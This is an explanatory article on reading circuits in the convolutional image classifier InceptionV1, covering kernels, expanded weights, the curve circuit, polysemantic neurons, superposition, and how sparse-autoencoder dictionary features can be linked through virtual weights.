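# Reading circuits between sparse dictionary features in convolutional networks

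## What is a circuit in a convolutional network, and what is a dictionary feature?

A convolutional neural network, used mostly on images, applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Training sets the numbers in those filters, called weights, and no engineer decides what each filter should detect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and the activity they produce to try to work out what the network computes.

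In March 2020, researchers at OpenAI began publishing work on circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They defined a circuit as a small set of neurons together with the weights between them. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things made this approach difficult. Later work therefore replaces neurons with dictionary features, which are units that a second, smaller network learns from the activity of the network under study.

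### Layers as grids of vectors

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways to display the inside of an image classifier, describes a layer's output as a three-dimensional cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is one of the layer's detectors. The numbers at a single position, one per channel, form the activation vector at that position. Because the layer runs the same detectors everywhere, a dog's ear produces much the same vector in the top left corner of the image as in the bottom right. In the circuits literature, "neuron" usually means a whole channel rather than one cell of the cube.

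The next layer computes its own cube from this one. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, write the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four axes: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Let δ stand for the two relative positions together, c for the input channel and o for the output channel. The activation of neuron o at position p is then

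$$y_o(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\beta_o + \sum_{\delta}\sum_{c} W_{\delta,c,o}\; x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $\beta_o$ is a constant for that neuron and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces any negative number with zero. In words, the layer takes a small window of activation vectors around p, multiplies every number in the window by its own weight, adds up the products, and outputs zero if the sum is negative.

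For fixed c and o, the weights form a small two-dimensional grid indexed by the offsets. This grid is the kernel from neuron c to neuron o, and it has 25 entries in a 5×5 convolution. A positive entry means that neuron c excites neuron o when c fires at that offset, and a negative entry means that c inhibits o. A connection between two neurons in a convolutional network can therefore be viewed as a small image, whereas in many other networks it is a single number.

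### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and sorts colour images of 224×224 pixels into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

The network begins with ordinary convolutions. The first layer applies 7×7 filters and produces 64 channels on a 112×112 grid. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halving the grid's width and height. Next come a 1×1 convolution with 64 channels and a 3×3 convolution with 192. Interpretability researchers label the three convolutional layers conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception modules" follow, which they label mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Each module sends its input through four parallel branches and concatenates their outputs into one longer vector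 at every position. For mixed3b, which receives 256 channels on a 28×28 grid, the figures from Szegedy and colleagues work out as follows.

| Branch of mixed3b | 1×1 convolution before the main step | Main step | Output channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | none | 1×1 convolution | 128 |
| 3×3 | down to 128 channels | 3×3 convolution | 192 |
| 5×5 | down to 32 channels | 5×5 convolution | 96 |
| Pooling | none | max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 64 |

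The four outputs add up to 480 channels. Together, mixed3b and the four layers before it have 1,056 neurons. Most of the detailed circuit work was on these five layers, known as "early vision".

The 1×1 convolutions in front of the larger filters are bottlenecks that save computation. A direct 5×5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need 25 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 weights. Reducing the 256 channels to 32 first takes 8,192 weights, and the 5×5 convolution from 32 to 96 takes another 76,800, so the branch needs only about a seventh as many. But the bottleneck makes the wiring harder to read. A neuron in the 5×5 branch has direct weights only to the 32 bottleneck channels, not to the 256 channels of mixed3a, and Szegedy and colleagues put a ReLU after every convolution, including the 1×1 bottlenecks.

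Deeper in the network, the grid shrinks to 14×14 and then 7×7 positions, while the vectors grow to as many as 1,024 channels in mixed5b. The network then averages the vectors over all positions and computes a score for each class.

### Circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the published series on InceptionV1, defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network". In other words, we pick out some of the network's features and keep the connections, or edges, that the trained weights make between them. The features sit in adjacent layers, and in a convolutional network the weight on an edge is a kernel of the kind described above. Many of the circuits Olah and colleagues studied have fewer than a dozen features.

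One of their examples is a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. Car-window detectors excite it at the top of its convolutional window, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. Once we know what the input neurons respond to, we can read the kernels as a rough description of a car seen from the side. The whole method uses knowledge of the nodes to interpret the weights, so it works only if we understand the nodes.

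The definition does not require the nodes to be neurons. Olah and colleagues also allow directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer, and their glossary gives the weight between two of them. Write one direction as a row vector u over the input channels and the other as a row vector v over the output channels, and let $W_\delta$ be the matrix of weights from all input channels to all output channels at offset δ. The edge is then

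$$k(\delta) = u\,W_\delta\,v^{\top}$$

one number for each offset, hence again a small two-dimensional grid. If u and v each contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the formula returns the ordinary kernel between two neurons. Olah and colleagues in fact held that features in general correspond to directions, and that single neurons are often just the convenient case. They labelled this claim speculative, along with the claim that features connect into circuits that people can understand.

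### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues allowed features to be directions as well as single neurons because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a less obvious property, such as a shiny roundness, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it makes the neuron fire strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and gleaming car fronts as separate things. They call such a neuron polysemantic. A neuron that fires for a dog's head whichever way it is turned is not polysemantic, because the things it responds to are related.

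Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because the weights between them no longer have a single interpretation. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one kernel between them covers 25 pairs of meanings. A strong positive weight might be due to only one of those pairs, and we can't tell which from the kernel.

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as a cause. Mixed4c has a car detector, but they found no equally pure one in the next layer, where the car feature appeared to be spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the idea, proposing that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own linear combination of neurons. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for exponentially many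 directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, though only n that are exactly so.

For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto its direction gives 1. Projecting onto either of the others gives −1/2, which a ReLU turns into zero, so a later layer can recover the feature perfectly. If two features are active together, each with strength 1, the three projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The later layer still recovers the right pair, but at half strength. Storing features this way causes little error as long as they are sparse, meaning that they are seldom active at the same time. Cars and dogs, for instance, seldom fill the same patch of a photograph.

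A neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on language models, also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy example that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

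Cammarata, who helped develop the superposition account of InceptionV1, no longer supports it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the superposition reading of the car circuit, which Cammarata and Olah had found together in 2019. Cammarata now argues that the network was not storing anything in the supposed car combination, because no later neuron reads it out. Nobody seems to have published a second circuit with the same structure. Cammarata instead proposes that architectural faults made the deep layers of InceptionV1 overflow, and that weak tools made those layers look worse than they were. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata calls all of this a working hypothesis.

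Researchers are having the same argument about language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) sampled cases of what a neuron adds to a model's output and found that about 1% or fewer combined two unrelated concepts. On the other side of the argument, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold as the models grew, even though their share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A neuron-by-neuron explanation is therefore longer for a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

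The dispute does not remove the practical problem for the original InceptionV1, the network whose circuits people have read. Cammarata reports that retraining its architecture still produces messy deep layers. But the dispute makes it less certain that those layers contain a definite set of cleaner features that the right tool could extract.

### Dictionary features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it from a few entries of a learned dictionary:

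$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here b is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed vector of the same length as x, and $f_i(x)$ is a nonnegative number that gives the amount of $d_i$ in x. For any given x, most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero. A dictionary feature is one entry i, with decoder direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i(x)$. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, which it needs in order to separate features in superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons and examined one with 4,096 entries most closely.

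Computing the activations is the encoder's job. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i\cdot(x-b) + a_i\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $a_i$ a constant. This is a crude way to solve a hard problem. Finding the sparsest combination of given directions that adds up to x is NP-hard in its exact form, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and one linear map followed by a ReLU can only approximate it. Bricken and colleagues partly wanted it crude. A stronger method might recover features that the network itself, built from the same simple operations, has no means of using.

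Training adjusts all these vectors to make two quantities small at once, the squared error of the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the activations:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A larger λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse. As the formula is written, however, halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by giving every decoder direction length 1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, leaves the lengths free and instead scales each activation by the length of its decoder direction.

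Other SAEs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features. A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values for each vector and sets the rest to zero. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of vectors that describe single pixels of the Earth's surface, uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole training batch of about 77,000 pixels, so one pixel may use more features than another. After training, the encoder instead keeps values above a fixed threshold, which is a running average of the smallest value kept in each batch. In that study, the encoder directions start as copies of the decoder directions, and training then changes both freely. A dictionary feature thus has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back, and the two can differ.

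When an SAE is applied to a convolutional layer, each input x is usually the activation vector at a single position. One image passed through mixed3b yields 784 vectors, from which Gorton samples ten and shuffles them with vectors from other images. The sampling favours positions with large activations because most of the grid covers uninteresting background. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise treats each image patch as a separate sample, with 768 input numbers and 8,192 output features. In a convolutional network, treating each position separately makes the encoder a 1×1 convolution followed by a ReLU, and the decoder another 1×1 convolution. A dictionary feature therefore has an activation at every position, as a neuron does. But the SAE has no access to neighbouring positions when it computes that activation, so any spatial arrangement,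 such as wheels below windows, must come from the network's weights.

Training does not use those weights. The loss is computed only from the activations of one layer, so a dictionary can achieve a low loss even if its features don't connect simply to those of the next layer. Gorton's dictionaries for the early layers of InceptionV1 contain features that are easier to interpret than the neurons they combine, and under the 2020 definition, such directions can be the nodes of a circuit. If they are better nodes than neurons, the next question is whether the weights between them can be interpreted.

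## How were circuits read from the weights between neurons?

The weights in a network's first layer are easy to understand, because each filter acts on red, green and blue pixel values and we can display it as a small colour picture. Deeper in the network, the inputs are hundreds of other neurons, and we can't interpret a large weight from channel 119 without knowing what channel 119 responds to. *Visualizing Weights*, by Voss and colleagues, describes the techniques that the InceptionV1 researchers developed for reading these deeper weights.

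### From one neuron to its inputs

The method starts with a single output neuron. For example, a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has a 5×5 kernel from each of the 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 weights in all, once we multiply out the branch's bottleneck (explained below). Voss and colleagues generally looked only at the inputs with the largest weights, positive or negative. We can rank whole kernels by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of a kernel's squared entries.

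The researcher then draws each kernel as a small grid, with different colours for positive and negative weights, and places it between feature visualisations of the input and output neurons. In one example, the input neuron detects dog heads facing right and the output neuron detects a dog's head together with its neck. The kernel between them is positive on the side where the head should be. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, which uses this example, Olah (2023) compared the pictures to variable names in a computer program and the weights to its instructions. A picture only labels a neuron, and if the label is wrong, so is the interpretation of every kernel attached to that neuron. The researchers also checked neurons against photographs and artificial images.

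A neuron has many inputs, so Voss and colleagues usually showed several kernels side by side, an arrangement called small multiples. For two families of related neurons, they drew a full grid with the input neurons along one edge and the output neurons along the other. Such a grid makes it easy to spot regularities that no single kernel reveals, such as a pattern that rotates from one row to the next.

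The weights can also be read one offset at a time across all input neurons, rather than one input neuron at a time across all offsets. The weights at an offset form a vector, and feature visualisation can produce an image for that combination of neurons. Repeating this at every offset gives a grid of images. For the car neuron in mixed4c, the grid shows the expected windows above wheels. The grid is a compact summary, but it fails if the weights at one offset favour two unrelated things, because a single image can't show both.

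### Factoring the weights

Inspecting the largest kernels one by one is tedious when dozens of inputs do much the same job, so in those cases Voss and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Its best-known success involves an unexpected family of neurons.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series on InceptionV1, describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire when there is fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. An object in focus against a blurred background often creates this pattern. For one of these neurons, mixed3a 110, most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors have the same two groups of inputs, but with the excitation and inhibition arranged at other angles.

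To test whether the two groups were real, the researchers factored the weights. With δ for the offset, c for the input neuron and o for the output neuron, as before, the approximation is

$$W_{\delta,c,o} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} S_{\delta,o,k}\,H_{k,c}, \qquad H_{k,c}\ge 0$$

Each row of H is a weighted group of conv2d2 neurons, and S records where in the window that group's activity excites or inhibits a given detector. The method is called one-sided because only S may have negative entries. Six detectors with 3×3 kernels over 192 input neurons have 10,368 weights. Two factors replace these with 384 numbers for the groups and 108 for the spatial patterns.

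Feature visualisation produced a busy, high-frequency texture for one group and a smooth, low-frequency texture for the other. The researchers then made artificial images, each with a single frequency, and rotated them. Both groups' responses depended on the frequency and hardly on the angle. A high-low frequency detector therefore combines two groups that have no orientation of their own, and its orientation comes entirely from how the weights arrange them in space.

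The two factors may have come out so cleanly because a 1×1 bottleneck between conv2d2 and these detectors already forces the weights into a form much like the factorisation. But the researchers found similar factors in other networks without that bottleneck, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The neuron conv2d2 181 is an exception to this pattern because it detects a contrast between textures and so already has some spatial structure, although its weights suggest that the detectors use it mainly as another sign of high frequency.

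A cruder version of the technique can be used without any knowledge of the neurons. Voss and colleagues reduced all the input channels of a neuron to three factors and displayed them as red, green and blue. This gives a quick check that training has produced some spatial structure. It also revealed horizontal stripes in nearly all the weights in the last layers of InceptionV1. They found these stripes in networks that average over all positions at the end.

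### Weights across several layers

Often the connection we want to understand isn't stored anywhere in the network as a single set of weights. Voss and colleagues dealt with this by computing expanded weights. In the simplest case a 1×1 bottleneck with weights A feeds a larger convolution with weights B. If we ignore the ReLU between them, the weight from input neuron c to output neuron o at offset δ is

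$$E_{\delta,c,o} = \sum_m A_{c,m}\,B_{\delta,m,o}$$

where m runs over the bottleneck channels. Every path from c to o contributes the product of its two weights. When both convolutions have spatial extent, the sum also runs over every pair of offsets that adds up to δ, so the resulting kernel covers a wider area than either of the originals.

Researchers don't need to write out these sums, because in a purely linear network the derivative of an output with respect to an input is the sum of the products of the weights along each path between them. Voss and colleagues therefore replaced each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one, or left it out. A ReLU, for instance, becomes a step that passes every number through unchanged. They then used software to compute the gradient of the modified network, which gives the expanded weights. The researcher doesn't have to know where the program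 stores the original weights.

Jumping over bottlenecks was a particularly important use. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, for instance, the few bottleneck channels carry so much information that they are often polysemantic. The neurons of mixed3a on the far side are easier to name. Expanded weights connect them directly to the output neuron, and most of the published kernels for neurons in these branches are of this kind. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this ignores one ReLU, but thought it useful to treat the two steps as a single weight matrix of low rank. (Low rank here means that the weights at any offset are mixtures of just 32 patterns over the 256 input channels.)

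Expanded weights can also reveal a structure that the layer-by-layer weights obscure. The neuron mixed3b 208 fires when the middle of its window is black and white. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all detect a boundary with colour on one side and black and white on the other. We could probably guess from this that the neuron joins several such boundaries around a central patch, but we would have to combine the five kernels in our heads. Voss and colleagues instead computed the expanded weights from conv2d2, which showed clearly that the neuron responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

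*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced the same circuit forward. A general colour factor and a black-and-white factor combine at various angles to form the boundary detectors. The next layer combines boundary detectors at different angles into neurons that respond to black and white in the centre and colour around it, or to the reverse. The network creates orientation in one layer and partly discards it in the next. The expanded weights skip the intermediate stage, which makes the overall function of mixed3b 208 easier to see but leaves out how the network computes it.

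The reliability of expanded weights depends on what the omitted nonlinearities do. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing them is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour, but argues that the result still gives a reasonable idea of counterfactual influence, which is how a neuron would have affected later layers if the neurons in between had fired. Even this estimate fails for some neurons, because excitation and inhibition that occur in different images cancel in the expanded weights.

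### The curve circuit

The most thorough test of the whole approach was on ten curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first established what these neurons respond to. Each fires for curved lines and edges in its own range of orientations, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. As a curve turns away from one neuron's preferred angle, that neuron's response weakens and the response of a detector with a nearby preferred angle grows. Together the ten neurons cover most of the full circle of orientations, and other units, including dictionary features that Gorton found later, fill some of the gaps.

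The neurons do not fire only for curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of them, mixed3b 379, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Cammarata and colleagues thought the rest came from labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. When they displayed which inputs had excited the neuron, many of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

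The circuit starts with filters in conv2d0 that respond to short edges at particular angles. Neurons in conv2d1 combine their outputs to detect an edge regardless of which side is dark. In conv2d2, a 3×3 convolution joins short edge pieces end to end to form detectors for lines and, where the angle changes slightly from piece to piece, tiny curves. Different colours on the two sides of a line excite the line detectors, and a change of colour along the line inhibits them.

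Larger curve detectors appear in mixed3a, but they have a flaw that Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. A detector for curves that bulge upwards, for example, also responds weakly to curves that bulge downwards. The ten detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

The weights between these two layers suggest why. A mixed3b curve detector receives a 5×5 kernel from each curve detector in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights in the kernel lie along an arc shaped like the curve. A smaller curve at any point on the arc excites the mixed3b detector if it runs in the right direction. When the two are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. A downward-bulging curve that produces an echo in one mixed3a detector will also strongly activate the detector for the opposite orientation, whose inhibition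 should then cancel the echo. If the two orientations are slightly different, the positive weights are stronger at the end of the arc where the small curve fits better.

In all these patterns, turning both the input and the output detector by 90 degrees also turns the kernel by 90 degrees and otherwise leaves it nearly unchanged, so one rule accounts for much of the grid of kernels between the two families. The published diagrams make this look tidier than it is, because Olah and colleagues deliberately picked four detectors with clean weights and even spacing. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a dictionary whose entries are small groups of directions instead of single ones, and one such group covers curves of every orientation in InceptionV1. On this account, the ten neurons sample one continuous quantity, the angle of the curve, and so do the features of an ordinary SAE.

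To check that they had understood the circuit, the researchers tried to build it themselves. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, they wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. They did not train any of these weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then showed artificial curves to both the hand-written neurons and the natural ones, which responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

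This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram. People easily see patterns in pictures of weights, but a mistaken account of how edges become curves would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. The result shows that the rules read from the weights are sufficient to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. The natural neurons may also do other things, since a hand-written copy can match their response to clear curves while leaving out thousands of small weights.

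*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the same progression, from colour contrast to lines to curves, in a vision transformer, an image network with a very different architecture.

Researchers can also check a circuit by changing the network. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the circuit.

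### Where the method stalled

Reading circuits this way took a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months, although they thought a glance was usually enough to grasp a family's main function. Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in early vision. If that means 80% of the 1,056 neurons there, they understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the deeper layers.

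Most of a neuron's weights remain unread even after someone has studied it closely. In the earlier example, five 5×5 kernels contain only 125 of the 6,400 weights. The others are mostly small, but there are so many that their combined effect could matter, and Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much these weights contributed. They hoped that networks trained to have few nonzero weights would avoid the problem, though they considered it speculative to apply lessons from such networks to ordinary ones.

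Factoring the weights makes them more manageable, but a factor may itself be polysemantic. InceptionV1 also applies a ReLU to each neuron rather than to each factor, so a factor made of twenty neurons depends on twenty separate thresholds. We therefore can't trace it back another layer as if it were one neuron. Each set of output neurons has its own factors, so a researcher has to translate them back into neurons before combining several circuits.

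Polysemantic neurons were the hardest obstacle to reading circuits from the weights. In the car circuit, for example, the car detector in mixed4c passes its signal to neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. If we label those neurons as dog detectors, we have to conclude that the network treats a car as evidence for a dog.

An invented example shows how such weights could make sense. Suppose a car activates four dog neurons at strength 0.5 each, while a dog activates only one of them, at strength 1. A later neuron adds up the four, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 for a car and 0 for a dog, so it is a car detector. Yet each of its four kernels, read separately, shows a dog detector exciting a car detector. The information about cars is in the combination of the four neurons, so we can't recover it from the individual kernels unless we already know which combination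 to look for.

Cammarata's change of mind leaves it in doubt whether InceptionV1 stores a car feature in its dog neurons. But the ambiguity is itself a problem for the method, because the weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons are the same whether they store a car feature for later use or serve no purpose. To decide between these, we need to know which directions the following layers respond to, and we can't learn that from a list of named neurons.

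Olah concluded in the 2023 talk that, in general, we can't really understand what the weights are doing until we understand how features are superposed. This is now less clear for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons gave as sparse a description of the computation as SAE features did, and they traced circuits directly between neurons.

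## How can convolution weights be rewritten as connections between dictionary features?

In the invented example of a car that activates four dog neurons, only the combination of kernels showed that the later neuron detects cars. A dictionary feature specifies such a combination through its decoder direction, which gives each neuron's share. We can add up the neurons' kernels in those proportions to get one kernel for the whole feature. If the next layer also has a dictionary, we can combine kernels the same way on the output side. Researchers call the resulting numbers virtual weights because the network doesn't store them.

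### Substituting the dictionary into the convolution

Let W[δ] be the matrix of weights at offset δ, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. (This is the transpose of the matrix $W_\delta$ used earlier for edges between directions.) Before the ReLU, the convolution's output at position p is the vector

$$h(p) = \beta + \sum_\delta W[\delta]\,x(p+\delta)$$

An SAE trained on the input layer lets us write each activation vector as

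$$x(p) = b + \sum_i f_i(p)\,d_i + \varepsilon(p)$$

where ε(p) is the reconstruction error. We substitute this into the convolution and take the dot product with $e_j$, the encoder direction of feature j in the output layer's dictionary:

$$e_j\cdot h(p) = c_j + \sum_i\sum_\delta V_{ij}[\delta]\,f_i(p+\delta) + r_j(p), \qquad V_{ij}[\delta] = e_j^{\top}\,W[\delta]\,d_i$$

Here $c_j$ collects the terms that don't depend on the image, and $r_j(p)$ collects the effects of the reconstruction errors. (Near the border of the image the constant changes slightly, because the network pads the missing positions with zeros.)

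For each pair of features, the virtual weights form a small grid that we can read like the kernel between two neurons. This grid is the edge between two directions that Olah and colleagues defined in 2020, with a decoder direction for one and an encoder direction for the other. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) proposed applying that definition to SAE features to find circuits in InceptionV1.

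The equation is exact for every image, but it covers only the linear part of the layer. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each channel of h(p) before the second SAE receives it, so $e_j\cdot h(p)$ generally differs from the number that determines whether feature j is active.

Work on language models uses a simpler form of the same weight. Those models have a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to, so features in different layers share one vector space. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. They showed that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by $d_i\cdot e_j$, with no weight matrix in between. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation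 Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call $d_i\cdot e_j$ an invariant edge because it is the same for every input. If an earlier feature strongly supports a later feature in one text, we can expect it to do so in another, unless features with negative edges are also active there.

Connections between positions are easier to read in a convolutional network than in a language model. A convolution moves information between positions with fixed weights, so the kernel already contains the spatial part of each connection. In a language model, attention moves information between words, and the strength of that movement changes with each text.

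### A two-channel example

Consider a one-dimensional convolution with two input channels, two output channels and a window three positions wide:

$$W[-1]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W[0]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W[+1]=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output channel compares the left and right values of the first input channel and adds the centre value of the second input channel. The second output channel copies the centre value of the first input channel.

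Suppose the input dictionary has three features, with decoder directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$, and the output feature has encoder direction $e=(0.8,0.6)$. To get the first entry for $d_1$, we multiply W[−1] by $d_1$, which gives (1, 0), and take the dot product with $e$, which gives 0.8. We compute the other entries the same way.

| Input feature | δ = −1 | δ = 0 | δ = +1 |
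|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1=(1,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| $d_2=(0,1)$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$ | 0.48 | 1.0 | −0.48 |

We can check the table on an input where the first feature is active with strength 2 on the left and the third with strength 1 in the centre. The kernels give 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0 = 2.6. We can also compute this directly from the activation vectors, which are (2, 0) on the left and (0.6, 0.8) in the centre. The convolution turns them into (2.8, 0.6), whose dot product with e is 2.24 + 0.36 = 2.6.

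The third kernel is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second because $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$ and convolution is linear. Training could not have given the third feature a different kernel without changing at least one of the other two. An eightfold dictionary on mixed3a has the same problem, with 2,048 directions in a 256-dimensional space. If 256 of those directions span the space, their outgoing kernels determine those of the other 1,792. Some virtual weights may therefore be large only because features share dimensions, and may serve no purpose in the network.

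### Encoder or decoder direction

The decoder direction is the natural choice for the upstream feature because it is the vector the feature contributes to the activation. For the downstream feature, there are reasons to use either the encoder or the decoder direction.

A feature's encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction so that it doesn't respond to other features with overlapping directions. Suppose a dictionary has two decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), so only the second feature is present. The dot product with the first decoder direction is still 0.6. An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) for the first feature avoids this error, because its dot product is 1 with the first decoder direction and 0 with the second. If we read the convolution's output with the decoder direction instead, we would count an input that produces the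 second feature as evidence for the first.

A feature's encoder and decoder directions can be far apart in practice. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between them for text embeddings, or an angle of about 55 degrees. The similarity tended to be lower for features with a close neighbour in the dictionary, as we would expect if encoders learn to subtract their neighbours.

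Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for treating a feature as a pair of vectors, its encoder direction and its decoder direction. They compared encoder directions with the vectors for input tokens, and decoder directions with the vectors for output tokens. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder comparison linked many features to coherent groups of tokens in the first layers, but hardly any after the first third of the model. The decoder comparison linked almost none in the first layers and more than half in the last. Llama has separate vectors for input and output tokens, which could explain part of this contrast and makes it weaker evidence that encoders and decoders differ. The two comparisons gave similar results in Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens and whose encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned.

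The main argument for the decoder direction is simplicity. It gives each feature a single vector, which we can use for both incoming and outgoing weights. The incoming weight then has a reasonable interpretation as how far an input pushes the layer towards the vector that the feature stands for. Another argument is that the encoder direction can produce confusing negative weights. With the encoder (1, −0.75), any input that raises the second channel appears to inhibit the first feature, even if the −0.75 is there only to distinguish two overlapping features.

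The encoder direction is still the better choice for finding out what activates a feature, because it approximates the calculation that determines the activation. Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both use it. Nobody seems to have compared the encoder and decoder readings in a convolutional network. The two readings are identical in Bozoukov's dictionaries, where tied weights make each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. Tying was meant to reduce the number of features that never activate, but it also prevents the encoder from subtracting a neighbouring feature.

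### Scaling

The size of a virtual weight is meaningful only once we fix the scale of the features. Doubling the length of $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles every weight leaving feature i. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) accordingly treats the SAE's decoder columns as feature directions and its outputs as feature activations only after suitable normalisation.

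The usual convention gives each decoder direction length 1 and multiplies the activation by the old length. We have to do this at both ends of the connection, which changes the virtual weight to

$$\tilde V_{ij}[\delta] = \frac{\lVert d_j\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,V_{ij}[\delta]$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of the downstream feature. For dictionaries like Gorton's, which leave the decoder lengths free, this step is necessary before comparing any two weights.

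Unit length puts the weights on the same geometric scale, but features also differ in how strongly they usually fire. A weight of 0.1 from a feature with a typical activation of 10 contributes 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 from a feature with a typical activation of 1 contributes 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the upstream feature's average activation when it is active corrects for this difference. Dividing the result by the same average for the downstream feature gives the contribution as a share of a typical downstream activation.

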